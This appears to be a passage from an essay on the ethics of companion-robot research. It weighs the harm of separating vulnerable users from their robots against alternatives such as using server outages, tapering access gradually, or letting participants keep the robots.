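Khan and Blagrove argue strongly against deliberately separating children, care-home residents or older people who need assistance from their robots. They are the most likely to come to depend on a robot and the least able to refuse its removal or cope with losing it. Someone else may have decided that a care-home resident should have the robot. Young children are still learning to calm themselves, and nobody knows how a robot affects that.

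One objection is that these people receive companion robots most often, so excluding them would leave makers guessing about the users most at risk. Robots will also break and loans will end regardless of any trial, but that is a reason to study those losses rather than cause more. Even without a planned break, a trial in care homes could compare the two versions' effects on loneliness and dependence.

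**Natural outages** are the main alternative. When a maker has to take its servers down for maintenance, researchers can ask users a few questions before and after. De Freitas and his colleagues used companies' changes to their products in much the same way. Outages usually affect everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. If the maker has to update its robots in batches anyway, it could choose the order at random, so that some owners have a working robot while others' robots are down. But an outage of a few hours can't show what a permanent loss would do.

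**Gradual tapering** is gentler than sudden removal. The robot might be available for an hour less each week, or a parent might take over the calming routine that the robot used to start. But tapering spreads any distress over weeks, which makes the distress harder to measure. For someone with dementia, a robot that is inactive every afternoon for no apparent reason could be more upsetting than one that has gone.

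**Letting participants keep the robot** avoids the separation. Researchers would lose the evidence about withdrawal, but they could still run the choice and puzzle tests and record who wanted to keep the robot. They must be able to honour the offer. In the Canadian telepresence project, Hung and colleagues found that participants wondered whether the robots would still be there after the study. Some care homes, already short of staff, worried about maintaining them. The trial's budget should therefore cover repairs, software and technical help for as long as researchers have promised people the robots.
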